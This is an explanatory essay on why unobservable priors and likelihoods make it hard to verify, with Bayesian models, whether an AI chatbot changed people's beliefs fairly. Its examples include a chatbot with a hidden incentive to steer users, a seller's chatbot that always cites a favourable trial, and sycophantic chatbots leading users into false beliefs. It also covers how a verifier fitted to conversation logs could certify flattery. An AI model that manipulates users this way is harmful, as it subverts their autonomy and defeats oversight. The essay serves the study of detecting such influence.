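# Unobservable Priors and Likelihoods as a Barrier to Verifying Influence with Bayesian Models of People

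## What a Bayesian check on influence needs to know

A Bayesian model of a person represents their beliefs as probabilities and their learning as the revision of those probabilities by Bayes' rule. Psychologists build such models to explain how people perceive, categorize and learn. Statisticians and philosophers also use the rule as a standard for what someone ought to believe, given their earlier beliefs and the evidence they have met. This standard suggests a test for influence by AI systems. When someone's opinion changes after talking to a chatbot, a checker can compare the change with the one Bayes' rule prescribes. If the two agree, the chatbot plausibly changed the person's mind by supplying evidence. If the person's opinion moved much further than the rule allows, something other than evidence may have influenced them.

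People want such a test because AI systems are now good at changing minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared language models with laypeople, professional canvassers and champion debaters in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. On average, the models moved opinions further than each group did. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with a human persuader.

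The trouble is that Bayes' rule needs two inputs that are in the person's head: their starting probability and their own view of how the evidence comes about.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The prior is the probability a person gives a claim before hearing a message, and the posterior is the probability the person gives it afterwards. The likelihood is how probable the person thinks the message would be if the claim were true, and how probable if it were false. Dividing the first of these by the second gives the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule is simplest in odds, where the odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false:

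posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 raises the person's probability and a ratio below 1 lowers it. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged, however vivid or well written the message, because the person considers the message equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true.

Suppose someone gives the claim that a supplement improves sleep a probability of 30%, talks with a chatbot, and then gives it 70%. The odds go from 3/7 to 7/3, an increase by a factor of 49/9, or about 5.4. This change follows Bayes' rule only if the person thinks that what the chatbot wrote was about 5.4 times as probable if the supplement works as it would be if the supplement does not.

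Such a ratio has to come from the person's picture of what the chatbot might have written. This picture is the information structure, which consists of every message the chatbot could have sent and the probability of each in each state of the world. A very small information structure would be enough for the sleep supplement.

| What the chatbot does | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
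|---|---|---|
| Cites a trial in the supplement's favour | 49% | 9% |
| Reports that it found no such trial | 51% | 91% |

Someone who holds this picture and hears about a trial moves from 30% to exactly 70%. If the chatbot had reported no trial, the same person should have dropped to about 19%. A more suspicious user, who thinks the chatbot has orders to promote the supplement and could find a favourable trial for almost anything, might put 49% and 45% in the top row. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.09, so the same words justify a move from 30% to only 32%, and nothing in the transcript shows which of the two users is reading them.

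In some settings, the sender discloses the information structure. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), a persuading model first states its schema, which gives the probability of each message in each state, and then sends a message that the listener interprets using that schema. Ordinary conversations don't include this disclosure, and a listener who receives one still has to believe it.

### The check in four steps

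A checker would first ask the person for a probability before the conversation starts, which gives the prior. The checker would then obtain the person's likelihoods for the message, or at least their ratio, and multiply the ratio by the prior odds to get the prescribed posterior odds. After the conversation, the checker would ask for the person's probability again and compare it with the prescribed one, allowing some margin for imprecise answers. In the running case, the person reports 30% before and 70% after. If the ratio is 5.4, the prescribed probability is about 70% and the person passes. If the ratio is 1.09, the prescribed probability is about 32%, so the person has overshot by 38 percentage points.

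So the verdict depends on the likelihood, which experiments on AI persuasion tend not to measure. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain choose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rate a related statement from 0 to 100. Each person then exchanged 5 to 10 turns with a chatbot, which in some conditions had a hidden incentive to steer them, and rated the statement again. Those ratings can loosely be treated as a prior and a posterior. The other measures were the participants' confidence, their opinions of the chatbot and their written reflections, none of which supplies a likelihood ratio.

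Even the two easier measurements need care. Hackenburg and colleagues had people rate their agreement with policy stances. Agreement with a policy is not a probability that something is true, and a likelihood is undefined without a fact of the matter. The check therefore suits factual claims far better than political preferences, though it could be applied to factual claims that a preference may rest on. The measured posterior also depends on when people are asked. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 participants 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

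### A model of the person inside a formal guarantee

The four steps grade one conversation after it has happened. A more ambitious plan would prove in advance that a system will not influence people improperly. The best-known template for such proofs is "guaranteed safe AI", which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes as a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The strongest guarantee is a proof, and weaker versions bound the probability of failure. The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on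 the side of covering too much.

They argue that the trouble is worthwhile because testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of release.

A verifier needs a world model because safety usually concerns outcomes, and without one it can only prove which outputs follow which inputs. Influence is a clear case, since the output is text and the outcome is a belief. A specification might require that no conversation leave a user more than five points from the posterior that Bayes' rule prescribes. Proving anything about this specification requires a world model that contains the user, including their prior and information structure. The four-step check then becomes a premise of the proof, and it grows because the verifier needs those inputs for every user and every message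 the system might send.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar case, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. They concede that a robust version of this rule would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world. They also doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They propose instead to specify a set of possible behaviours for each human and have the verifier check the specification against all of them. For beliefs, this would mean using a set of priors and likelihoods instead of a single guess, though the set may be too wide to be useful.

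Some existing models of people could be used in a Bayesian check. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a simulated listener whose beliefs form a Bayesian network, a graph of related propositions with probabilities attached. The networks come from 27 belief graphs with an average of 3.45 beliefs each. At every turn, a language model breaks the persuader's message into small arguments, the network treats each argument as evidence for or against certain beliefs, and the language model writes the listener's reply. The listener's prior and its way of reading evidence are known because its builders specified both, but neither is visible in a real user.

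Critics questioned the world model early on. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objected that the scheme mostly relocates the safety problem, since someone must still show that the world model matches the world. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, urged extreme scepticism about strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the 2024 paper, answers both. It grants that the guarantees hold only relative to a model, but argues that the model can be sound without being exact. For example, a model on which the temperature stays below 50 degrees supports a useful proof if the temperature does stay below 50, even though the model doesn't specify the actual temperature.

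That is a good answer for temperatures, but in the same reply its author largely concedes the point for conversation. The author does not consider the approach promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety, and thinks it less suited to problems that depend on the actions of individual humans, which the law of large numbers cannot smooth out. Both limitations apply to a check on influence, which concerns individual users in open-ended conversation.

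The scheme has since stayed on research agendas, but its applications have moved elsewhere. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area and notes that formal world models remain hard to construct. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the largest effort in this area, a programme called Safeguarded AI, since mid-2024. By November 2025 it had dropped its plan to pay a dedicated team for machine-learning work. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Nora Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, that the £18 million planned for that team has been redirected to mathematical tooling. She also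 judges a timely international consensus on AI "gatekeepers" less likely than before, and makes cybersecurity the initial focus. Her list of possible applications includes cryptographic libraries, processors, power grids and epidemiology, but not what people come to believe.

### Identification

Behind the missing likelihood is a problem that better questionnaires alone may not cure. A quantity is identified if the available data fix its value. It is not identified if two different values predict the same data. Suppose all a checker knows is that someone now gives a claim 70%:

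- A prior of 60% and a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 give a posterior of 70%.
- A prior of 10% and a likelihood ratio of 21 give a posterior of 70%.

One of these people was nearly persuaded already and heard weak evidence, while the other was doubtful and heard evidence they took to be very strong. Asking for their posteriors a thousand times, or to three decimal places, would not tell them apart. This is a failure of identification, unlike ordinary measurement error, which more data can reduce.

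Even after measuring a person's prior, a checker needs a likelihood ratio from a source other than the person's change in belief. If someone moves from 30% to 70% by following Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio must be about 5.4. But whether the person followed Bayes' rule is what the checker is trying to learn. If the checker infers the ratio from the two beliefs and then tests the beliefs against it, everyone will pass. Theorems about which belief changes can be rationalized by some prior and likelihood make this point general.

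Even if someone found the ratio, it would not reveal the whole information structure. A user who puts 98% and 18% in the top row of the supplement table has the same ratio as one who puts 49% and 9%, and both end at 70% after hearing about the trial. But if the chatbot had found no trial, the first user should have fallen to about 1% and the second to about 19%.

### Three questions that a single check runs together

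Even if every number were known, the comparison would test only whether the person applied Bayes' rule to the evidence as they understood it. It would not test whether they understood the evidence correctly or whether the system treated them fairly, so passing it would show less than the word "legitimate" suggests.

The trusting user, who puts 49% and 9% in the top row, moves to 70% even if the suspicious user is right that the chatbot has orders to promote the supplement and would cite a trial 45% of the time if the supplement did nothing. In that case the trusting user's arithmetic is correct, but the information structure is wrong. Economists call such a person a misspecified Bayesian, someone who applies Bayes' rule correctly to a wrong account of where the evidence comes from.

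People talking with persuasive AI often seem to be in a similar position. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation (a correlation of 0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasive effect. Listeners who wrongly assumed that their partner checked its facts would produce this pattern, but so would listeners who did not weigh the evidence and were simply swayed by the number of claims.

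Whether influence is fair depends on how the system chose its messages. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes manipulation as the deliberate subversion of honesty, transparency and human autonomy, unlike rational persuasion, which relies on transparent goals and on evidence that holds up under the listener's scrutiny. Checking that a listener updated correctly cannot show whether a system met that standard. The simulations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) show that even ideal Bayesian users can spiral into false beliefs when a chatbot tells them what they want to hear.

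The amount of belief change doesn't show whether the influence was fair either. Shen and colleagues ran four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion on their conversations, and the scores did not track how far people's beliefs had moved. This need not count against the detectors, since a manipulative message that fails to persuade is still manipulative. But it does mean that a large shift in belief and an unfair method have to be established separately.

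How fairly a chatbot presents evidence also doesn't determine whether a user ends up with an accurate belief. A user who knows that a chatbot argues only one side, and discounts what it writes accordingly, can form an accurate belief from a slanted selection of evidence. Another user might read a balanced summary from an honest chatbot, treat a single trial as proof, and end up 95% sure of a claim when the evidence supports only 40% confidence.

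## Why almost any belief change fits some prior and likelihood

Rationalizing a belief change means finding a prior and an information structure under which the change obeys Bayes' rule. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have worked out when such a pair exists, and for a claim that is either true or false, it almost always does. Their results differ in what the researcher observes and in how inaccurate people's expectations about the information they would receive are allowed to be.

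### One person, one change of mind

A likelihood ratio of 49/9 explains the person's move from 30% to 70% on the sleep supplement, and some ratio fits any such move. Deb and Renou (2021) use this fact in a short construction with two possible messages. They assign the message that arrived any pair of probabilities with the required ratio, and assign the other message the remaining probability in each state. Someone who starts at 30%, believes these probabilities, and applies Bayes' rule ends at exactly 70%.

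The construction works for any two probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, and a researcher can repeat it turn by turn. Suppose a user reports 30%, 50%, 40% and then 70% during a conversation. Likelihood ratios of 7/3, 2/3 and 7/2 reproduce this sequence, even if the user picked the numbers at random.

Beliefs held with certainty are the exception. The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved the general result in 1982, and *Superconditioning* (Huttegger, 2024) explains and extends it. Diaconis and Zabell asked when one can imagine a richer set of possibilities containing a proposition that, once learned, turns the person's prior into their posterior. The person need not be able to put this proposition into words. It exists if and only if there is a constant B such that no possibility's posterior probability exceeds B times its prior probability. With finitely many possibilities,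 the person only needs to have already considered possible everything they consider possible now, so a belief at 0% can never rise and a belief at 100% can never fall. In practice, someone who drags a slider to 0 may mean "very unlikely", and a checker who records that answer as 0.5% can rationalize any later belief short of certainty.

The same constant B limits how strongly the person can have expected the message. For a move from 30% to 70%, the smallest B that works is 7/3, so the person can have given the message a probability of at most 3/7, or about 43%. This is because the message arriving and the claim being true cannot together be more probable than the 30% the person first gave the claim. By the same reasoning, someone who moves from 1% to 99% must have given the message a probability of about 1% or less. This hardly restricts anything when the message is a chatbot's reply, because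 the reply is a particular string of perhaps several hundred words, and nobody gives any such string a probability anywhere near 1%.

Huttegger asks whether this way of representing learning is too permissive. He grants that the imagined propositions may be mathematical artifacts that match no real difference in evidence, so he treats their existence as necessary but not sufficient for rational learning. He also notes that forgetting, manipulation and misinformation can shift probabilities without new evidence. Even if flattery had raised the supplement user's probability from 30% to 70%, a suitable proposition would still exist.

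### A crowd with the same starting point

Finding one information structure that fits many people at once should be harder. Suppose everyone starts at 30%, different people receive different messages, and the researcher records each person's posterior. Huttegger extends the one-person theorem to this case, showing that a single information structure can produce all the posteriors if and only if the prior is a weighted average of them.

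For a true-or-false claim the proof takes a few lines. Call the prior p. Give each posterior q a positive weight w, so that the weights sum to 1 and the weighted posteriors average to p. Then let the message that leads to q have these probabilities:

probability if the claim is true = w × q / p

probability if the claim is false = w × (1 − q) / (1 − p)

Each line sums to 1 over all the messages, so this is a proper information structure. The person's overall probability for the message is w, and updating on it by Bayes' rule gives q. The theorem also holds in the other direction. Someone who is sure they will be more confident tomorrow already has reason to be more confident today, so anyone who follows Bayes' rule must expect their later belief to equal their current one on average.

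In *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, Shmaya and Yariv (2016) studied this problem for laboratory experiments. Their condition is that the prior lies in the relative interior of the convex hull of the posteriors, meaning that it is a weighted average of the posteriors in which each has positive weight. For a single claim, this means that either nobody's belief changed, or some people ended above the prior and others below it.

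The weights need not match how often the messages really come. Suppose 90% of the group go from 30% to 70% and the other 10% go to 20%. The average posterior is 65%, more than twice the prior, and most observers would suspect that something other than evidence was at work. But the group could still have followed Bayes' rule, because weights of 20% on the higher posterior and 80% on the lower one average to exactly 30%. These weights mean that people expected the discouraging message 80% of the time, when it actually came 10% of the time, so they were badly wrong about the source. A researcher who also required them to be right about the source would require the average posterior to equal the prior, which economists call Bayes plausibility, and the group would fail.

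One person's response can decide whether Shmaya and Yariv's condition holds. Suppose a thousand people start at 30%. If 999 move to 70% and one falls to 29%, the condition holds. If all of them move to 70%, it fails, because no average of their new beliefs equals 30%. *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2021) traces the failure to the assumption that people consider possible all the messages that can actually arrive, and no others.

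Shmaya and Yariv argue that an experiment on updating always tests the theory of updating together with the subjects' conjectures about how the experiment works. If the researcher doesn't restrict those conjectures, "anything goes", and even behaviour that looks like overconfidence or clinging to old beliefs is consistent with standard updating. They find that the theory becomes testable when the protocol restricts what subjects can reasonably suppose, for example by generating the information during the experiment. Someone reading a chatbot's reply hasn't seen how it was produced, so their conjectures about that are almost unrestricted.

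### A message that never arrives

Molavi drops the assumption that people consider only real messages possible. The only requirements are that a person has some joint probability distribution over the truth and the messages, does not rule out a message that actually arrives, and revises by Bayes' rule. In every other respect, the set-up favours a researcher trying to detect violations of the rule, who has better data than anyone checking real conversations. The researcher observes everyone's beliefs without error, everyone starts from the same prior and interprets messages in the same way, and the crowd is large enough to reveal the full distribution of posteriors.

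Even so, very few observations are inconsistent with Bayes' rule. The observations are consistent with it if and only if, for some constant c, the average posterior gives no event more than c times its prior probability. For a claim whose prior is strictly between 0 and 1, every distribution of posteriors meets this condition.

The proof adds a phantom message that nobody ever receives. Let p be the prior and m the average posterior after the real messages. The proof supposes that people expect each real message with 1/c times its true probability, and the phantom message with the remaining probability. It also supposes that the phantom message would have left them with a belief of (c × p − m)/(c − 1). Their expected posterior is then m/c from the real messages plus (c × p − m)/c from the phantom one, which sums to p, as Bayes' rule requires. A large enough c keeps the belief after the phantom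 message between 0 and 1.

The case in which everyone moves from 30% to 70% shows the difference between the two conditions. It fails Shmaya and Yariv's, because nobody ended below 30%. It passes Molavi's, and the smallest workable c is 7/3, which gives

0.3 = (3/7) × 0.7 + (4/7) × 0

On this reading, everyone thought the message had a 3/7 chance of appearing, and their belief would have dropped to zero without it. Larger values of c also work. Each row below describes a view of the chatbot under which moving from 30% to 70% is exactly the right update.

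| Chance of the message, overall | If the claim is true | If the claim is false | Belief if the message had not come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 100% | 18% | 0% |
| 21% | 49% | 9% | 19% |
| 10% | 23% | 4% | 26% |
| 1% | 2.3% | 0.4% | 30% |

In the second row, the user trusts the chatbot and thinks it might have reported that it found no trial. A researcher cannot tell from the group's beliefs which row is right, because the rows differ only in expectations and nobody saw the other message.

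A phantom message can describe an ordinary deception. Suppose a seller sets up a chatbot to cite a favourable trial every time. Each user wrongly assumes the chatbot is an honest adviser that would have admitted to finding nothing, a mistake the seller has every interest in preserving, and moves from 30% to 70%. The group satisfies Molavi's condition, and the resulting rationalization is accurate, because the users were misspecified Bayesians.

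Molavi concludes that almost any non-Bayesian way of revising beliefs is observationally equivalent to Bayesian updating with a wrong model of the messages. Economists have tended to treat the two as rival explanations. Some keep Bayes' rule and assume people misunderstand their evidence, while others replace the rule with confirmation bias or a tendency to judge by resemblance. If Molavi is right, beliefs recorded before and after a message will rarely be enough to distinguish these explanations. Researchers need another measurement, such as people's forecasts of their own future beliefs, which Bohren and Hauser ask for.

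*Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025) states the condition more intuitively. It is enough for the prior to contain a "grain" of the average posterior, meaning that the prior is a mixture of the average posterior and some other distribution. The equation with 3/7 and 4/7 is such a mixture. A variant that uses partitions of the possible states is both necessary and sufficient, but it is equivalent to the grain condition when there are only two states.

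Some belief changes fail Molavi's condition, but they concern quantities without an upper limit. For example, someone's probabilities for extreme share prices might fall off very quickly before a conversation and slowly after it. The ratio of new probability to old then grows without limit as the price rises, so no constant c is large enough to cover it. The condition rules out this thickening of the tails, but it rules out nothing when the number of states is finite and the prior excludes none of them, as with the supplement.

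### Choices, and people who move apart

A checker who distrusts stated probabilities might look at people's choices instead. Deb and Renou analyse data in which a researcher sees which of two options each person picks in each period, but does not know anyone's preferences, priors or information. They assume that everyone receives the same information and picks an option when the shared belief passes a personal cutoff.

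In one example, two employers read the same applications and decide whom to interview. Employer 1 invites a certain man and rejects a certain woman, and Employer 2 does the reverse. If the employers share beliefs about the applicants' productivity and each applies the same cutoff to men and women, Employer 1's choices imply that both believe the man is more productive, while Employer 2's choices imply the opposite. So either the employers did not share beliefs or at least one of them used different cutoffs for men and women. The second possibility makes the test useful for detecting discrimination.

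Deb and Renou prove that such a reversal is the only pattern their basic model excludes. Their argument doesn't use Bayes' rule, so people who share beliefs could be forming them by any method. Once a researcher has found beliefs that fit the choices, the odds construction supplies a prior and likelihoods that produce those beliefs under Bayes' rule. This is why they write that "Bayesian updating itself is not testable".

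The Bayesian model can rule out some choices when people have the same information, but chatbot users rarely do. If each person may have private signals, with no restriction on how those signals are related, the model fits any set of choices. Deb and Renou make it partly testable again by assuming that people agree on whether a piece of news is good or bad and disagree only about how strong it is. The model then rules out some patterns of choice in consecutive periods, provided that the underlying fact stays the same. If the fact may change from one period to the next, the model again fits every pattern.

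People also don't always agree on whether news is good or bad. Psychologists had often treated belief polarization, in which two people with opposing views see the same evidence and each becomes more confident, as irrational. In *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) used Bayesian networks to show that polarization can follow from Bayes' rule. Two people who agree on the likelihoods must update in the same direction if the network contains only the claim and the evidence, but they can update in opposite directions if it includes another variable on which their priors differ.

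In the supplement case, that variable might be the chatbot's honesty. Suppose two users agree that an honest chatbot would praise the supplement 80% of the time if it works and 20% if it does not. They also agree that a chatbot paid by a seller would praise it 20% of the time if it works and 80% if it does not, because sellers buy praise for products that would not sell on their merits. The first user is 60% sure that the supplement works and 90% sure that the chatbot is honest. The second is 40% sure that the supplement works and 20% sure that the chatbot is honest. When the chatbot praises the supplement, the first user's belief that it works rises to 81% and the second's falls to 24%. Both users have applied Bayes' rule correctly, using the same conditional probabilities.

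This shows that polarization can be rational, but not that any particular case of it is. If someone simply disliked the chatbot, their belief would also fall from 40% to 24%. To tell rational updating from dislike, a checker would have to know what the person thought of the chatbot before it wrote anything.

### The dispute among psychologists

Psychologists have long argued about the same freedom to choose priors and likelihoods in models that explain behaviour rather than judge it. *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (Jones and Love, 2011) objects that Bayes' rule itself explains little. The interesting content of a Bayesian model lies in the hypotheses and priors that the modeller attributes to the mind. If nobody measures those independently, a good fit may reflect the modeller's ingenuity more than the subject's reasoning.

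Bowers and Davis (2012) made a stronger version of this argument in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*. They argued that researchers can adjust priors, likelihoods and the assumed penalties for error after seeing the data, which makes the models unfalsifiable. They added that simpler non-Bayesian theories usually predict the data about as well. Their claim about priors and likelihoods is close to what the theorems prove for two-state beliefs.

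Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* that the critics had misdescribed the purpose of Bayesian models and had not compared the approach with specific alternatives. *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition* (Xue and Rahnev, 2026) summarizes their position: Bayesian inference is best understood as a framework for explaining why cognition is as it is, not as a falsifiable hypothesis about the procedures the mind runs. This is a reasonable defence of a research programme, since a framework can be useful through the models it inspires, and a particular model with its priors written down can still fail.

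The defence does not help a verifier. A scientist can accept a flexible framework because later experiments will weed out bad models, but a verifier has to reach a verdict from one conversation. The critics' complaint therefore matters more in verification than it did in psychology.

Xue and Rahnev think the debate stalled because the two sides were talking about different levels. They rely on the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a mind solves, the procedure it uses and the neural machinery that carries out the procedure. The claim that cognition is Bayesian usually concerns the problem, and at that level it is hard to refute. Xue and Rahnev propose testing a narrower claim about the procedure, which they call the explicit-Bayes hypothesis. For a given task, researchers compare candidate models and check whether the best-fitting one computes with Bayes' rule.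 A rival model might just compare the strength of the internal evidence with a threshold.

The test still allows people to have wrong priors, but it is demanding because one model has to fit many conditions. In Xue and Rahnev's example, subjects judge the tilt of small striped patches under four priors, four reward schemes and four levels of contrast, which makes 64 combinations. Few models are plausible for such a simple task, and a wrong prior that explains one combination will often misfit others. So far, such comparisons have concerned how confident people are in what they have seen, and models without Bayes' rule have done better. Xue and Rahnev call these findings preliminary, and some come from their own laboratory.

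They also say the method can't decide between a Bayesian and a non-Bayesian model that predict the same responses. The hypothesis is then neither supported nor rejected until someone collects data that distinguish the models. They consider memory for real-world events too complex for the method because too many models are possible. An open-ended conversation with a chatbot looks at least as complex, and it provides only one condition, compared with 64 for the striped patches.

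A negative result would also not invalidate the check on influence. Someone who uses a rule of thumb still passes if they reach the belief Bayes' rule prescribes, because the check depends only on the resulting belief. Judged that way, almost any belief fits some prior and likelihood.

### A verifier who chooses the inputs afterwards

Suppose two auditors receive the same record, in which the supplement user's belief rose from 30% to 70%. The auditor the developer hired assumes the user trusted the chatbot and passes it, while a hostile auditor assumes the user was suspicious of the chatbot and fails it.

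A hostile auditor can even fail a conversation that changed nothing. If the user had stayed at 30%, an auditor who assumed a likelihood ratio of 5.4 could conclude that the user should have reached 70%, and that something in the conversation stopped them from giving the evidence enough weight. If nobody measured the prior, the range of possible results is wider still. For a user now at 70% and a likelihood ratio of 1.6, a prior of 60% produces a pass, while a prior of 10% gives an expected belief of 15% and a failure by 55 points.

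This can happen even when the developer is honest. To prove that users stay within five points of the prescribed posterior, a developer needs a model of those users, and would naturally fit a Bayesian one to logs of earlier conversations. Fitting selects the likelihoods that best reproduce the belief changes in the logs, so if flattery changed those users' beliefs, flattery will count as strong evidence in the fitted model. A verifier could then give a valid proof that flattered users end up within five points of the prescribed posterior, but the proof would establish only that new users respond to flattery much as the old ones did.

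The remedy is to fix the prior and the likelihood before looking at the posterior. If an auditor has committed to a likelihood ratio of 2, a user who began at 30% should move to 46%, so a user who reaches 70% has overshot by 24 points. The developer may object that 2 was too low, and may be right, but now needs evidence about how that user read the message.

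## What can be tested without knowing the evidence

An auditor who cannot specify a likelihood can still test a record of beliefs if people's expectations are accurate. This means that, for example, about 30% of the claims people give a 30% probability are true, and that each message arrives about as often as people expected, both when the claim is true and when it is false. The auditor does not need to know the messages or the probabilities people attached to them. The assumption rules out mistaken frequencies and expected messages that never arrive, which could otherwise explain almost any record. Bayes' rule then limits how beliefs can move on average.

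### Beliefs must average to the prior

Take a claim with prior p and a message that has probability a if the claim is true and b if it is false. The message's overall probability is

w = p × a + (1 − p) × b

and Bayes' rule takes anyone who receives it to the posterior q = p × a / w. Multiplying both sides by w gives w × q = p × a. Now add this up over every message that could arrive. The values of a sum to 1, because some message must arrive if the claim is true, so the weighted posteriors sum to p.

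When expectations are accurate, the message arrives with frequency w, so the average of the recorded posteriors should equal the prior. In the supplement example, someone who trusts the chatbot hears about a trial 21% of the time, and their belief rises to 70%. The other 79% of the time it falls to about 19%, so the average is 30%, the same as the prior.

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, prove that this condition, Bayes plausibility, is the only restriction Bayes' rule places on the posteriors. In their example, a prosecutor and a judge both start with a 30% probability that a defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts at 50% or above. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate but must report whatever he finds. The investigation that gives him the best chance of a conviction always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7.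 An incriminating result occurs with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 and raises the judge's probability of guilt to 0.3/0.6 = 50%, just enough to convict. Any other result lowers it to zero.

The judge convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent, and her estimates of the probability of guilt still average 30%. She also knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions. A chatbot that chose its evidence in the same self-interested way would pass any test of Bayes plausibility if its users understood what it was doing.

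### How often people can become confident

The same average limits how many people can end up nearly sure. Suppose people start at p and a share s of them end at q or higher. Nobody's probability can be negative, so these people alone contribute at least s × q to the average. The average is p, which gives

s ≤ p / q

If users' expectations are accurate, those who start at 30% can reach 70% at most 3/7 (43%) of the time. This is the same 43% that limited how strongly a single user could have expected the message. A chatbot reaches this limit if it always cites a trial when the supplement works and cites one 18% of the time when it doesn't. The prosecutor also reaches his limit, which is 0.3/0.5 = 60%. The limit also applies to beliefs in the middle of a conversation, because an auditor can end the record at the first turn where the user reaches 70%.

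Suppose an auditor records 100 conversations about 100 unrelated claims, and the person's belief in each claim starts at 30%. On average, at most 43 of these beliefs should end at 70% or above, and 55 would be hard to explain by chance. The average final belief is often a more sensitive test. If beliefs typically move by about 20 points, chance alone shifts the average of 100 independent conversations by about 2 points, so an average rise of 5 points would look suspicious.

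### Movement and uncertainty

People can change their minds far too much even when their average belief stays the same. Someone who swings between 30% and 70% every few minutes shows no trend, but it is hard to believe that they keep receiving strong evidence and never become surer. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) turned this intuition into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*.

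With beliefs written as fractions, movement is the sum of the squared changes in belief. Uncertainty at a belief p is p × (1 − p), which is greatest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero when the person is certain. For someone who follows Bayes' rule with accurate expectations, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever the messages are.

Suppose a belief moves from 50% to either 70% or 30% with equal chance. The movement is 0.2² = 0.04 in both cases. Uncertainty falls from 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, also a drop of 0.04.

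The proof takes one line of algebra. If a belief moves from p to q, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1) × (p − q)

The first factor is fixed before the message arrives, and the second averages to zero by Bayes plausibility, so their product also averages to zero. Adding up the steps extends the result to records of any length. If everyone moves from 30% to 70%, movement is 0.16, and all of it is excess because uncertainty is 0.21 both before and after.

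When p is 50%, the first factor is zero, so the two sides agree however unreasonable the update is. A chatbot that moved every user from 50% to 75% would pass, with 0.0625 on both sides, even though average belief rose by 25 points. An auditor should therefore also test whether the average belief drifts. Augenblick and Rabin note that a drift test will presumably be better at detecting a bias that always favours one answer. They add that suspecting such a bias requires some knowledge of what the answers mean to people, which someone auditing a seller's chatbot has.

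### What the test finds in real records

In the paper's 2019 manuscript, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three sets of records. They divided average movement by average reduction in uncertainty. Bayes' rule predicts a ratio of 1, so a ratio of 1.2 means 20% more movement than predicted.

| Record | Events | Movement divided by uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of geopolitical events by 3,408 volunteers, 2011–2014 | 291 | 1.20 |
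| Win probabilities from the baseball website Fangraphs, 2006–2010 | 11,753 | 0.93 |
| Prices of sports bets on the exchange Betfair, 2006–2014 | 286,257 | 1.05 |

Excess movement seems to be a lasting trait of individual forecasters. Among those who made more forecasts than average, the correlation between excess movement in the first and second halves of a year was 0.71. The Betfair figure fell to 1.01 when Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. They suggest that the Fangraphs algorithm's predictions may move too little because baseball has changed since the games it was trained on.

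Noise in people's answers can look like excess movement. If someone reports their belief with a random error whose standard deviation is σ, each change gains 2σ² of excess on average. Noise could explain the volunteers' result if errors were about 13 points at a belief of 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible. Short chatbot conversations are more vulnerable to this problem. A user who moves a slider casually could easily be off by 5 points, and errors of that size add an average of 0.005 of excess per change, about as much movement as a real change of 7 points. Rounding has smaller and less predictable effects in Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, although rounding to the nearest 10% raised the result to 1.09 in one case.

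The forecasters made their predictions years before modern chatbots existed, so their 20% excess movement shows roughly how people update without one. An auditor who found the same figure among chatbot users would have no reason to blame the chatbot. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. A single turn of conversation is usually weak evidence, so even an honest chatbot may produce excess movement. A fairer test would compare a chatbot's users with people who read the same facts elsewhere.

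Overreaction and underreaction can also cancel out when an auditor pools many records. A result of 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone updated correctly.

### How many records the test needs

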